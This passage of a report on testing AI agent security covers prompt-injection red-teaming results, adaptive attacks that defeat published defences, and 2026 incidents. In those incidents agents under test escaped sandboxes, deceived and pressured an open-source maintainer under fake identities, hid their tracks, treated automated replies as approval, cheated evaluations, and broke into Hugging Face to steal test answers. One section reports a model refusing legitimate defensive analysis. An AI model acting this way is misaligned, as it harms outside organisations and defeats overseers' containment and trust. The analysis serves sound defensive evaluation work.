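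Most of the models also ran with extended reasoning switched off. That may matter, because 35% of the rerun attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded without it and 30% with it. The paper's authors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but this is less worrying because the organisers didn't tell participants which model they were attacking.

Gray Swan has continued the competition. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a model from the developer Reflection, lists further rounds up to August 2026. It also describes a three-week bug bounty on production agent harnesses, which should be closer to the conditions a company's own agent faces.

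### Attackers who adapt to the defence

An adaptive attacker studies a defence and changes the attack to get round it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences this way. Ten were meant to prevent or detect prompt injection, and two to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden content out of a model. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

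The automated attacks work by trial and error. A program proposes a wording, sees how the defended system responds, keeps the more promising versions and revises them. The team chose the method it thought most likely to work against each defence, and also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. These are some of the results on prompt injection:

| Defence | How it is meant to work | Success of adaptive attacks |
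|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and flags repeated tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

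MetaSecAlign let through only 2% of AgentDojo's standard attacks, and the two prompting defences let through as few as 1%. The PIGuard filter stopped every standard attack when Ma and colleagues put it in front of DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The comparison is not exact because the two teams used different set-ups, but it suggests that PIGuard's perfect score was due more to weak attacks than to a strong filter.

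On a subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. A certifier that relied only on an automated attacker would miss some weaknesses that people can find.

The 90% figure comes from tests of whether a defence could be broken at all, so it does not predict what will happen to a deployed agent. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker plenty of computing power and, in the attacks on filters, access to the filter's confidence score, which someone sending tickets to a support agent would not have. They accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks.

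All 12 defences try to make a model resist hostile text or detect it, and none limits what the agent is allowed to do. The results are therefore a strong reason not to accept a filter or special training as an agent's only protection, but the experiments did not test a rule that restricts who the support agent can email.

### What developers report about newer models

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. The overview does not describe the attacks or report how often they succeeded against either model. The claim may well be true, but it can't be used to check whether either model meets a minimum security baseline.

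Other evidence suggests that models are improving. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the test by Peters-Gill and colleagues. Gemini 3 Pro fell for 16% of the attacks that Dziemian and colleagues reran, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the rerun attacks came from a competition that did not include Gemini 3 Pro, so none were written for it, whereas some had already succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's 11% was likewise measured before red-teamers developed attacks for the new model. A developer's injection rate is much more informative if people had time to attack that particular model and the developer reports how many attempts they made.

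### Live actions that nobody had asked for

In July 2026 AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for agents to break into. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in 10 of those runs the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Nobody had hijacked the agents, which were trying to solve the challenge AISI had set.

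In the most serious case, an agent left its task and tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The agent also planted hidden instructions meant to hijack other people's AI coding tools. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

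Several safeguards were off or missing:

- AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools.
- It had disabled the cyber classifiers, which are filters that developers use to block harmful hacking.
- It had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened.
- The prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but according to OpenAI it did not tell the agents how they could and could not use the internet.
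- In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the intended scope.

Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets under these conditions. He is right that open internet access made the attacks possible, but it doesn't explain why an agent would choose to deceive people. AISI says that some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions needed to solve the challenge properly. Agents also misbehaved in other runs. A week before it discovered the incident, AISI had reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

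The runs are good evidence that agents can take unsanctioned actions, but they don't reliably show how often this happens. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, or about 3%. These runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by a single agent. AISI had designed the runs to measure hacking ability, not obedience, and it can't yet say when the agents understood that their actions were real.

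The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through the anonymity network Tor. AISI then stopped the runs within about an hour. A baseline that requires logs but no alerts could leave a company with a full record of an incident that nobody noticed for days. AISI is now adding real-time monitoring and finer network controls, on the principle that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

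### A simulated supply-chain attack

In September AISI studied the same kind of behaviour without affecting real systems. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the testers put the model in an isolated environment and gave it a summary of earlier failed attempts at its task. The model could then give up, keep trying within its scope, or attack third-party software on a simulated internet.

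According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on out-of-scope software, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2%. AISI had again switched off the cyber classifiers. Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

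Astra often asked for permission before attacking, whereas the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. If a baseline requires human approval, the software should therefore block the action until an authorised person approves it, and a default reply must never count as approval.

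If AISI ran each model equally often, these percentages are consistent with as few as 48 runs per model. With 48 runs, GPT-5.5's record of no completed attacks would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The test counts only completed attacks, so a weaker model can get a low score because its attempts fail. AISI's main concern is that a model may behave differently once it detects signs of a simulation. This could raise the rate if the model treats the situation as unreal, or lower it if the model acts as though it is being watched.

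The two newer models rank in the opposite order in OpenAI's own tests. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-5.6 Sol "went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time", compared with 0% for Astra. In OpenAI's simulations of more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

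Both sets of results could be right, because Astra may keep to its limits better in routine work and still be more likely to complete a long, unauthorised attack when it is stuck. But a standard based on OpenAI's scope test would rank Astra above Sol, and one based on AISI's simulation would reverse that order. Until evaluators know which situations make agents exceed their task, a single out-of-scope rate is a weak basis for approving a model.

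### Whether a numerical threshold is defensible

A universal limit on attack success rates is not defensible at present, because whether a model passes depends on how it is tested. If a standard set the limit at 2%, MetaSecAlign would have passed on AgentDojo's standard attacks but failed badly against an adaptive attacker. Claude Opus 4.5 would have passed if the standard counted individual attempts, but failed if it counted scenarios in which any attack worked. Standardizing the test procedure would make scores comparable, but the limit would still be arbitrary, because nobody has shown that agents below a particular rate suffer fewer breaches.

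The main argument for still setting a number is that vendors will otherwise choose their own. Numbers help buyers compare models tested in the same round, since the models' ranking stayed largely stable during the Gray Swan competition. A buyer could reasonably reject a model that did much worse than its competitors, but even the best model may not be safe enough.

A fixed set of known attacks can also serve as an easy entry check. If an old, public attack still works on an agent, the vendor has something to fix, but the buyer learns little if none of them works. Nasr and colleagues make the same point about evaluations in general, which they say can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

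A strict numerical limit is much easier to defend for controls in ordinary software. Testers can replace the model with a script that requests forbidden actions, as though a hijacking had already succeeded, and require the controls to block every request. For the support agent, the script would try to email an outside address, open another customer's record and send data out through an image link. The limit should be zero successful requests, because a working rule should refuse every time, however an attacker words the injection. A small company could afford this test, but probably not a public competition. It would still have to look for routes the script doesn't cover.

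### Why a fixed set of attacks goes stale

Published attacks can end up in a model's training data, as the SWE-bench Verified problems did. To limit this, the organisers of the Gray Swan competition published the test environment and only 95 of the attacks, none of which worked on any closed model. They test models against the full set on request. They also gave each developer the attacks on its own models so that it could fix the weaknesses. This is sensible, but the same attacks will be less informative in later tests of that developer's models.

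Rising capability can quickly make a test obsolete. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its fastest run cost about $50. Zero Energy measures hacking ability, not resistance to hijacking, but tests of out-of-scope behaviour can also become obsolete, because a containment measure that stopped an earlier agent may not stop a more capable one.

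A standard that takes a year or more to agree on therefore can't sensibly include the attacks themselves. It could specify who renews them, how often, and how much time people get to attack each new version. Vendors would then have to accept that an agent they haven't changed can fail a test in the autumn that it passed in the spring.

### From a laboratory rate to deployed risk

The expected number of harmful hijackings is roughly the number of hostile inputs multiplied by the chance that each one fools the agent and the chance that no other control stops the damage. Laboratory tests mostly measure the chance that an input fools the agent. If 0.5% of hostile tickets fool the support agent, a company that receives 20 of them a year should expect one hijacking in ten years, while one that receives 20,000 should expect 100 a year. Restricting recipients and records could prevent nearly all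 of the resulting leaks at either company without changing the 0.5%.

AISI measured its rates of out-of-scope actions on models without their usual cyber classifiers, so the public versions should do less harm. OpenAI has also added monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever Astra uses tools in its public products. It is uncertain how much this helps, because Astra sometimes succeeded in tests where OpenAI told it to evade its monitors, and OpenAI says that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's.

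A deployed product can also have faults that no test of the model would find. In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and uses a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the team found two conventional software vulnerabilities that at first looked useless to an attacker because of other protections. The team then combined them with agent hijacking in an attack that worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites they had logged into.

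## Joint tests by governments and industry groups

A pass mark is useful only if two evaluators testing the same agent reach the same verdict. Two joint efforts from 2025 offer some evidence on whether they do. Government AI institutes from several countries tested agents together, and at the end of the year the industry consortium MLCommons published a draft scheme for rating agent products.

### The international network's exercise

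*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests of AI agents by the European Commission and institutes from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK, all members of the network now called NAAIMES. UK AISI describes the exercise as the network's third joint one, after rounds in November 2024 and February 2025. The network first released results in July 2025 at a meeting in Vancouver, which the European Commission covered in *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025), and the full report followed in January 2026. The report withholds the models' names because the institutes mainly wanted to learn how to test agents.

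Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led one on cybersecurity. The Singapore strand used 156 tasks, mostly from public benchmarks such as AgentDojo and AgentHarm. Kenya wrote ten of the 156, on frauds such as phishing and impersonation. The institutes translated the tasks and 132 simulated tools from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Singapore then ran two agents once on every task in all nine languages. Model A was a large model with private weights, and Model B was a smaller one with public weights. Human graders marked each of the roughly 2,800 runs as a pass, a fail or impossible to assess.

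### What counted as a pass

The rule for passing depended on the type of task:

- **Malicious requests (93 tasks).** The user asks for something harmful, such as another person's chat history. Only an outright refusal passes.
- **Ordinary requests with an injection (38 tasks).** The agent passes if the hidden instruction fails. It fails if it refuses the user's own request.
- **Ordinary requests with a risk in them (25 tasks).** A file of tweets to post might include a password, for example. The agent passes if it does the job safely or asks for clarification.

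Model A passed 46% of tasks and Model B passed 23%, averaged over the nine languages. The best pass rates were about 99% in the network's previous exercise, which tested models in conversation. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the drop is only weak evidence that agents are harder to make safe.

The low scores also include failures in which the agent did no harm. On ordinary requests that contained a risk, an agent failed if it couldn't operate its tools, and execution failures affected about 30% of benign tasks in English. The pass rate therefore counts an agent that broke down the same as one that gave away a password. France's team concluded that a single pass rate across all three types is extremely hard to interpret, and recommended reporting each type separately.

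A model could also score better because it was less capable. Model B did 8 percentage points better on the leakage tasks in Farsi than in English. The Canadian graders suspected that it was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi, since its tool calls failed much more often in that language. They expect models to become less safe in Farsi as their abilities in the language improve.

Canada's team also tried a small safety filter on the Telugu prompts. It flagged 99% of the fraud prompts and 96.5% of the leakage prompts as harmful. But 50 of the 79 leakage tasks began with a harmless request. If the team ran the filter on all 79, the filter must have flagged nearly all of those requests too, and under the exercise's rules an agent that refuses them fails.

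### Where the graders disagreed

Two language models graded the same runs as the human graders. Model C's verdicts differed from the human ones on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and those of the smaller Model D differed on 23% to 41%. The models were usually more lenient than the human graders, but both were stricter in Mandarin.

Some of these disagreements were plain mistakes, such as when the model graders classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as benign. Others came from the rule. When an agent started on a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, people failed it for partly complying, while some model graders passed it because it hadn't finished. Either reading is defensible, so a standard would have to specify one.

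Japan's figures for the English tasks show how much the choice of grader can matter:

| Type of task | Model A: people | Model A: model grader | Model B: people | Model B: model grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious request | 49% | 66% | 33% | 53% |
| Ordinary request with an injection | 66% | 26% | 8% | 13% |
| Ordinary request with a risk in it | 68% | 68% | 28% | 72% |

In the last row, human graders scored Model B 40 points below Model A, while the model grader scored Model B slightly higher. A buyer who relied on the automated score would have picked the wrong agent. Japan's team warns that its model labels may not match those in the main report. Its human scores for Models A and B are close to the other institutes' figures, but it is unclear which of the two model graders the team used.

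The exercise gives less evidence on whether human graders agree. Australia, Japan and Korea checked Singapore's grades for the English runs, but Seah and colleagues don't publish an overall rate of agreement. Broad scores in the national appendices seem to agree closely. Canada gives Model A 57% in English, France and Korea give it 60%, and all three give Model B 24%. Narrower scores vary more. On the 25 ordinary requests that contain a risk, Japan passes Model B on seven (28%) and Australia on three (12%). Australia attributes most of Model B's failures to tools that didn't run properly, so the teams may have treated broken runs differently. Some graders also tended to choose pass or fail for runs that others marked as impossible to assess.

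Graders need the full trajectory to judge a run correctly. Korea's team found that some agents warned against a harmful task and then did it anyway, while others used the harmful tool and then refused in their final message. A grader who read only the final message would pass the second kind of run. But even with the full trajectory, graders can't determine whether, for example, an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing on such cases before the test.

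### What the cybersecurity strand found about settings

In the cybersecurity strand, the agents had to hack into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. Scoring required little judgment because an agent either submitted the right string or didn't. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office used two open models, Models E and F, to study how the test's settings change the score. These tests measure hacking ability, not safety, but several of the lessons apply to both.

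The testers ran each task ten times. Uncertainty about the average success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. On Intercode, the easier of two benchmarks, Model E succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in 49% of the tasks, and Model F did so in 57%. A single run would therefore have given a partly random result on about half the tasks, and the fraud and leakage strand used only one run. Five attempts may be enough to estimate an average, but the Gray Swan competition showed that they are too few to represent a persistent attacker.

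Doubling the limit on the text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), produced almost no extra successes. Model E hit the limit on 81% of its failed tasks in the harder benchmark, Cybench, but mostly because it kept repeating itself. The testers suggest setting the limit just past the point where extra tokens stop helping. More capable models may benefit more from a higher limit.

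**Randomness.** A setting called temperature controls how varied a model's output is. Model E's success rate fell at high temperatures while Model F's barely changed, probably because other settings already restricted Model F's output. The report's list of key findings swaps the two models. In the other strand, Korea varied Model A's temperature and found no significant effect on safety. A standard should at least require testers to record these settings, since their effect differs between models.

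The testers found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. In one task, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py", which caused four out of ten attempts to fail.

The result most relevant to a baseline is that agents found ways around the removal of tools. When the testers removed the agents' Python tool but left Python installed, the agents ran it from the command line. When the testers instead removed the command-line tools, the agents issued the same commands from inside Python. Success rates fell only slightly. A list of permitted tools therefore blocks an action only if none of the permitted tools can perform it, so an assessor should check both the name of each tool and what it can access.

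No report of a later joint exercise on agents seems to have appeared by early December 2026. NIST hosted network members in San Diego in December 2025 to discuss automated evaluations, but the network's 2026 best-practice document leaves out agent evaluations. UK AISI (2026) lists the United States as a network member, but not among the named participants in the earlier exercise, although the testers used CAISI's version of Cybench.

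### The MLCommons ladder

The MLCommons scheme started from a question that organisers put to participants at a summit in May 2025. They asked which evaluations a buyer would need to decide whether to launch an agent that could place an order or issue a refund. According to MLCommons (2025), 34 organisations attended.

*Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025), published in December, describes a prototype ladder that rates a product on one kind of task at a time. The examples below are for an agent that books flights.

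| Rung | What the agent must show | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| R0 Research grade | Promising results on research benchmarks | No good evidence that any agent can book flights |
| R1 Capable | It does the task in usual circumstances | Books Paris when the customer asked for London |
| R2 Bounded | It keeps to its supported tasks | Tries to buy concert tickets |
| R3a Confidential | It protects private data | Books a man onto his ex-girlfriend's flight, revealing her plans |
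| R3b Controlled | It consults the user and gets consent | Charges a stored card without asking |
| R3c Robust | It copes with unusual or unclear requests | Guesses which Portland the customer means |
| R4 Secure | It resists attack and misuse | Sells a first-class ticket for $1 when told to |
| R5 Reliable | It is predictable, fair and honest about its actions | Gives a false reason for a high fare |

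A product has to meet a reliability threshold on one rung before anyone tests it on the next, except that MLCommons would test the three R3 rungs in parallel. The order is mainly meant to save money, because thorough tests for thousands of tasks would cost far more than anyone is likely to spend. McGregor and colleagues argue that nobody cares whether an agent keeps to its limits if it can't do the job, and that a tester has to know an agent's limits before making any other claim about it. Security comes late because agents that fail the earlier rungs are rarely secure, and because security tests can reuse the earlier ones.

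The prototype sets no numerical threshold for any rung. The MLCommons website gives an invented example in which a shop-stock agent called BodegaBot scores 90% on capability and moves up, while a rival scores 54% and becomes "not eligible" for the remaining tests. BodegaBot later scores 23% on robustness, so it never reaches the security test. The capability threshold in this example would lie between 54% and 90%.

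The real results all concern R0. McGregor and colleagues used public leaderboard scores from τ-bench and its successor to check how often agents passed four runs in a row at airline booking, retail orders and mobile phone support. No agent did well enough on these tasks to justify building an R1 test. On a fourth task, running a simulated vending machine business, performance "may have" been good enough. MLCommons had not by then tested any product for confinement, confidentiality or security. Models have improved considerably since December 2025, so these R0 results are out of date.

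Using R0 as a filter could also delay the later tests needlessly, because a wrong answer key, like those the Princeton team found in τ-bench, can make a good agent fail all four runs. McGregor and colleagues accept that a high score on a research benchmark can be misleading, but they treat a low score as good evidence that agents aren't ready.

The release candidate that MLCommons posted in February 2026 changes little. It has the same version number (0.1), date (1 December 2025), rungs, order and R0 findings, and it still has no thresholds. McGregor and colleagues now call the ladder a "progressive evaluation framework" instead of a collection of benchmarks, which is more accurate because most of the benchmarks don't exist yet. They describe R0 as "proof of concept" evidence. The list of authors grows from 33 to 39, with new contributors from Intel, Meta and elsewhere.

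### Whether one rung could be the minimum

R2 seems a natural choice for a minimum security baseline because an agent that keeps to its task should do less harm, but the proposed test could miss harmful actions. It asks the agent to do things outside its job and checks whether it refuses. The support agent could refuse every request for concert tickets and still email the customer database to a stranger after reading a hostile attachment, because sending email and querying the database are both part of its job.

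R4 would cover the attachment, but it comes after five other tests. The ladder's order makes sense for deciding which tests to build first, but it is a poor guide to what an agent needs before public release, because a clumsy agent with database access can leak as much as a competent one. Companies do deploy mediocre agents, and a buyer could easily mistake "not eligible" for a missing test result instead of a warning. The ladder's fictional car sales agent was inspired by a real dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. McGregor and colleagues list that incident under R4, yet they suggest that dealers could consider a trial of the fictional agent before it reaches that rung. They do assume that a manager approves every sale, and this approval would prevent the $1 deal and improve security more than any of the agent's scores.

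A security minimum would therefore have to include parts of several rungs: limits on tasks and data, consent for serious actions, and resistance to attack. It could leave capability and most of R5 to the buyer. Some of these tests can be run before an agent is capable. For example, one test uses a script in place of a hijacked model, so it works regardless of the real model's ability.

The ladder can't require separate credentials or logs that the agent can't alter, because its principles must not prescribe how a developer builds the agent. It requires a way for the user to interrupt or veto an action, but a support agent's user may be the attacker, so the company needs its own way to stop the agent. Testing one task at a time also doesn't show what happens when several individually safe agents pass data to one another, as in the CaMeL experiment with job applicants.

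Success also depends on whose interests the agent serves. The first version of the ladder covers only agents that work for the company deploying them. Under R5, if a customer would accept either a premium or a basic ticket, the agent succeeds by booking the premium one. An agent working for the customer would presumably fail if it did the same. Evaluators can't agree on a verdict until the standard specifies whom the agent works for.

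### Comparing the two approaches

The joint exercise is better for comparing evaluators, because several institutes graded runs of the same two agents. It is weaker for comparing agents, because it used 156 tasks with one run of each. At that sample size, a score of 57% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so part of Model A's 10-point drop from English to Farsi could be due to chance. The ladder should eventually be better for comparing products, since every product would face the same test for a given task. So far there is no data on whether two laboratories using it would give a product the same rating.

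Much of the exercise's cost came from translation and human grading, and these costs would recur with every new model. The ladder avoids spending on products that seem unready, but each new task needs its own series of tests and regular replacements for leaked questions. A small company could probably consult a published rating but not afford to commission a new test.

The two projects keep different things secret. The exercise concealed the models' names and used mostly public tasks, which outsiders can inspect but developers may have used in training. MLCommons plans to name the products and hide the individual test questions. For agents sold as general-purpose, it may also hide which kinds of task it will test, so that developers can't prepare for only those. Hiding the questions protects better against contamination, but it makes it harder for a vendor that fails to check whether the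 test was faulty, and faulty tests are common enough for this to matter. An independent reviewer with access to the hidden questions would help.

Neither project can keep an unsafe agent off the market. The institutes did not aim to pass or fail products. MLCommons could withhold a rating, but that would matter only if buyers, insurers or regulators acted on it. The working group's chair is from Google, and its contributors include people from Microsoft and Meta, so companies that make agents would help set the thresholds for their own products. A buyer could already write one of the rungs into a contract, but would have to set the pass mark.

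## What incidents and audits of real agents show

In 2026, agents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were testing broke into the systems of organisations that had no part in the tests. These cases show which basic controls failed outside a simulation, but not how often agents fail. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion column by an executive at the security company Mitiga, says the four companies disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions in training or evaluation between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. It estimates that the true number is probably over 80. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that many of the companies' own researchers think there may have been hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes. The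 estimates differ so much partly because the public usually learns of a case only if a developer looks for it and publishes it.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, could turn known software flaws into working attacks. According to TechTarget's *OpenAI models escape containment, hack Hugging Face*, the agents escaped their isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw in a package-registry proxy (software that relays code packages). They worked out that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, held the answers to the test, and they broke into its production systems to get them. Express Computer's *When the sandbox breaks* adds that OpenAI had deliberately loosened the models' guardrails for the test, and that the agents gained access to internal datasets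 and credentials.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement before it knew an AI company's test was responsible. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, after its own security team had noticed unusual activity. OpenAI also said the unreleased model had escaped internal sandboxes in earlier tests, without attacking anyone outside, so the company had some warning that its containment could fail.

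Hugging Face asked a leading American model to help analyse the attack, but the model refused to process the malicious code because it could not tell a defender from an attacker. The team instead used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, which also let them keep stolen credentials and other sensitive data on their own systems. A company that plans to use AI in an investigation should check beforehand that the model will do the work.

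### Tests that had a live internet connection

Anthropic's three breaches had a simpler cause. According to TechRadar, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner left the test machines on the live internet, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation. Anthropic went back over its cybersecurity evaluations, more than 141,000 runs in all. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that the review turned up three cases of a model reaching real systems from a test environment that a third party ran. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed until Anthropic told them. In one case, a model published a malicious package to a public registry, and real machines downloaded and ran it.

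OpenAI had a similar failure in a test run by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models. The model had internet access, although its instructions said it did not. The fictional target had the same name as a real website, which the model attacked. Irregular later traced the incidents its customers had publicly disclosed, which appear to include Anthropic's, to a single fault in one evaluation scenario. These cases are therefore weaker evidence of a widespread problem than their number suggests, but they show that one supplier's mistake can affect several developers.

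Less is public about the other cases. TechRadar's columnist says the victims included the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the government agency that runs the health insurance scheme, and that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. CyberScoop links to an August NPR report about a breach of an outside firm during Meta's security testing. The report's URL gives the cause as a "sandbox error".

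### Which controls failed

The table compares each case against five basic controls. "Irrelevant" means the control would not have addressed the cause. A dash means CyberScoop, SC Media, TechRadar, TechTarget and Express Computer give too little detail to judge.

| Case | Network limits | Scoped credentials | Monitoring | Shutdown | Notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Present but bypassed | Present but bypassed; agents gained extra privileges | Present but too late | Not used in time | Victim had already found the breach |
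| Three organisations (Anthropic) | Absent | Irrelevant | Missed the breaches until a later review | Not used in time | After the review |
| Real website attacked by mistake (OpenAI, Irregular) | Absent | Irrelevant | — | — | Irregular notified affected parties |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | — | — | — | — | After 84 days |
| Three companies (Google) | — | — | — | — | About four months before Google confirmed it |
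| Outside firm (Meta) | Sandbox error | — | — | — | — |

Network limits are the control most clearly linked to these breaches. In the Anthropic and Irregular cases, someone could probably have found the fault before the first run by trying to open an outside web page from inside the test environment. A baseline should require that check, because both companies had evidently relied on an incorrect description of the environment.

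The same check would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, since OpenAI's isolation presumably worked until the agents found the flaw in the proxy. No short checklist can rule out unknown flaws. An operator can still set an alert for the first connection that the isolation should have blocked, and have software stop the run when it fires. Shutdown depends on monitoring, because a stop button did little good in cases the operator discovered days or weeks later.

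SC Media's commentator argues that companies paying for outside tests should have a contractual right to know whether their runs used a wrongly configured environment, since the evaluator may discover the error months later. To tell them, the evaluator has to record which version and configuration each run used, who approved them and what changed later.

The support agent has to send messages, so its network limits would be a short list of permitted destinations. The company can test the limits the same way, by trying to reach a destination that isn't on the list.

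### Why the cases give no failure rate

Three cases in Anthropic's 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000, but most of those runs may have taken place in environments with no route to the internet, where a breach would have been impossible. A useful rate would count only the runs in which an agent could have reached a real system, and Anthropic's total doesn't separate those out. In the UK AI Security Institute's July tests, where the agents had internet access, 10 of 122 runs included unsanctioned actions.

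That figure is no better as an estimate for ordinary products. The Eurasia Review op-ed *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* warns against reading it as a failure rate for commercial AI, because the institute had switched off some safeguards. Most of the other 2026 cases also came from tests, several of which were tests of hacking. An agent that answers questions about parcels has much less reason to attack anyone. But it works with real customers and credentials all day, and its owner may watch it less closely than OpenAI watches an unreleased model.

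The cases are also self-reported. A developer that reviews 141,000 runs will find more incidents than one that reviews none, so a buyer should not treat a developer with no disclosures as the safest choice.

### The ten federal practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but say some may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. According to The Vanguard USA, CISA is thinking particularly of unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. The practices cover five stages, and National Law Review summarises them in full.

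**Prepare**

1. *Technical controls.* Operators limit each agent to the access and network destinations its task needs, use fresh infrastructure for each run where possible, and block unintended communication between agents. They state the limits in the agent's instructions and design the controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit mistakes.
2. *Readiness.* They define how to score an incident's severity, run drills, give outsiders a way to report problems, and work with independent auditors. A run starts only if senior leaders are satisfied with its risk.

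**Detect**

3. *Monitoring.* Operators watch the model, the harness, the host computer and the network. They also place "canaries", traps that reveal when an agent has gone beyond its limits.
4. *Protecting the monitors.* They keep agents away from monitoring processes and logs, attack the monitors in tests, and treat a model's output as possibly containing an exploit aimed at the monitor.

**Respond**

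5. *Evidence.* Operators preserve model weights, test environments, logs and blocked tool calls as far as the investigation needs them. People verify the key facts, and models from a different family provide a cross-check.
6. *Shutdown.* Software stops the affected runs automatically and pauses similar agents. Operators then revoke the credentials that the agents accessed and rebuild compromised environments. Their shutdown policy also covers a monitor that fails or that someone tampers with.

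**Recover**

7. *Restart.* Operators rebuild from verified copies, confirm that each control works, and replay the incident to see whether the strengthened controls would have caught it.

**Report**

8. *Affected parties.* Operators notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including organisations it passed through on the way to its final target.
9. *Government.* They meet their legal reporting duties, then voluntarily share details of incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA.
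10. *The public.* They publish details where appropriate, as early as feasible.

Practice 7 comes closest to a pass-or-fail test, because an operator can replay the record of an escape against the repaired environment while an auditor watches. If OpenAI had followed this practice after the unreleased model's earlier escapes, it would have had to show, before continuing, that its repairs stopped them. That might not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, since a replay tests only the route an agent has already used.

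The advice on recovery during training is less familiar from ordinary computer security. Training a model on an escape as soon as the developer discovers it could, if done badly, reinforce the behaviour or teach the model to hide it better. The agencies therefore recommend recovery procedures that avoid both outcomes, but finding them is still a research problem.

Other items are hard to check. An outsider learns little from confirming that senior leaders were "satisfied", because a careless executive may be satisfied easily. The agencies also leave severity scores partly to future work, so two companies could rate the same escape differently. The document is better as a source of requirements than as a minimum baseline. Network allowlists, a reporting channel for outsiders and a tested restart would suit a baseline, but a company that rents its model from OpenAI can't preserve the model's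 weights.

The practices could gain some force without becoming law. Frances Green, a lawyer writing in National Law Review, expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and the new definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. She contributes to a task force in NIST's AI consortium, so she knows the work well but is not independent of it. She also notes that keeping reasoning traces and logs as evidence can conflict with a company's duty to hold as little personal data as possible.

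### Who watches the agents and who audits the watchers

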